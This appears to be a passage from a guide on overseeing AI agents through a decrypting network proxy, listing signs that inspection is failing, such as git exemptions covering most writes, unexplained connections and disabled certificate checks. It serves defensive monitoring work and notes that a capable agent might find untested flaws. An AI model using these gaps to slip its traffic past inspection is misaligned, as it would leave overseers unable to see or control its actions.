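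One round of tests isn't enough, since the appliance studies found updates that introduced new flaws. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check its controls, and plans to have its own models attack them continuously. Passing the tests shows that the known controls work as intended, but a very capable agent might still find a flaw that nobody has tested for.

### Signs that inspection is failing

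The clearest warning sign is a growing list of exempted tools. Each exemption may be sensible on its own, because a developer needs a tool that rejects the proxy's certificate. But the number of exemptions matters less than the traffic they cover. Suppose git accounts for 2,700 of the fleet's 3,000 daily writes. Exempting git would leave the scanner with only 300, and the company would still bear all the risks of running a decrypting proxy. An overseer should track the share of writes that bypass the proxy and set a limit in advance. Above that limit, the company should either make the exempted tools work with the proxy or stop decrypting and put its effort into capture on the agents' machines.

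Other signs appear in the logs:

- Agents keep requesting the same refused hosts. The allowlist may be too narrow, in which case developers will soon ask for broad exceptions.
- The proxy records connections that no step in a transcript explains.
- Reviewers close alarms within seconds, or nobody opens them.
- Nothing has raised an alarm for weeks, including the overseer's own test markers.
- Settings that turn off certificate checks appear in the company's repositories.
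- Managers ask for message logs in order to judge employees, or staff keep the logs longer than the policy allows.

A lack of alerts is the hardest of these to interpret. It may mean that the agents are behaving well, or that the proxy stopped inspecting their traffic after an update. A test marker sent every week would show within a few minutes whether the proxy is still inspecting the traffic.
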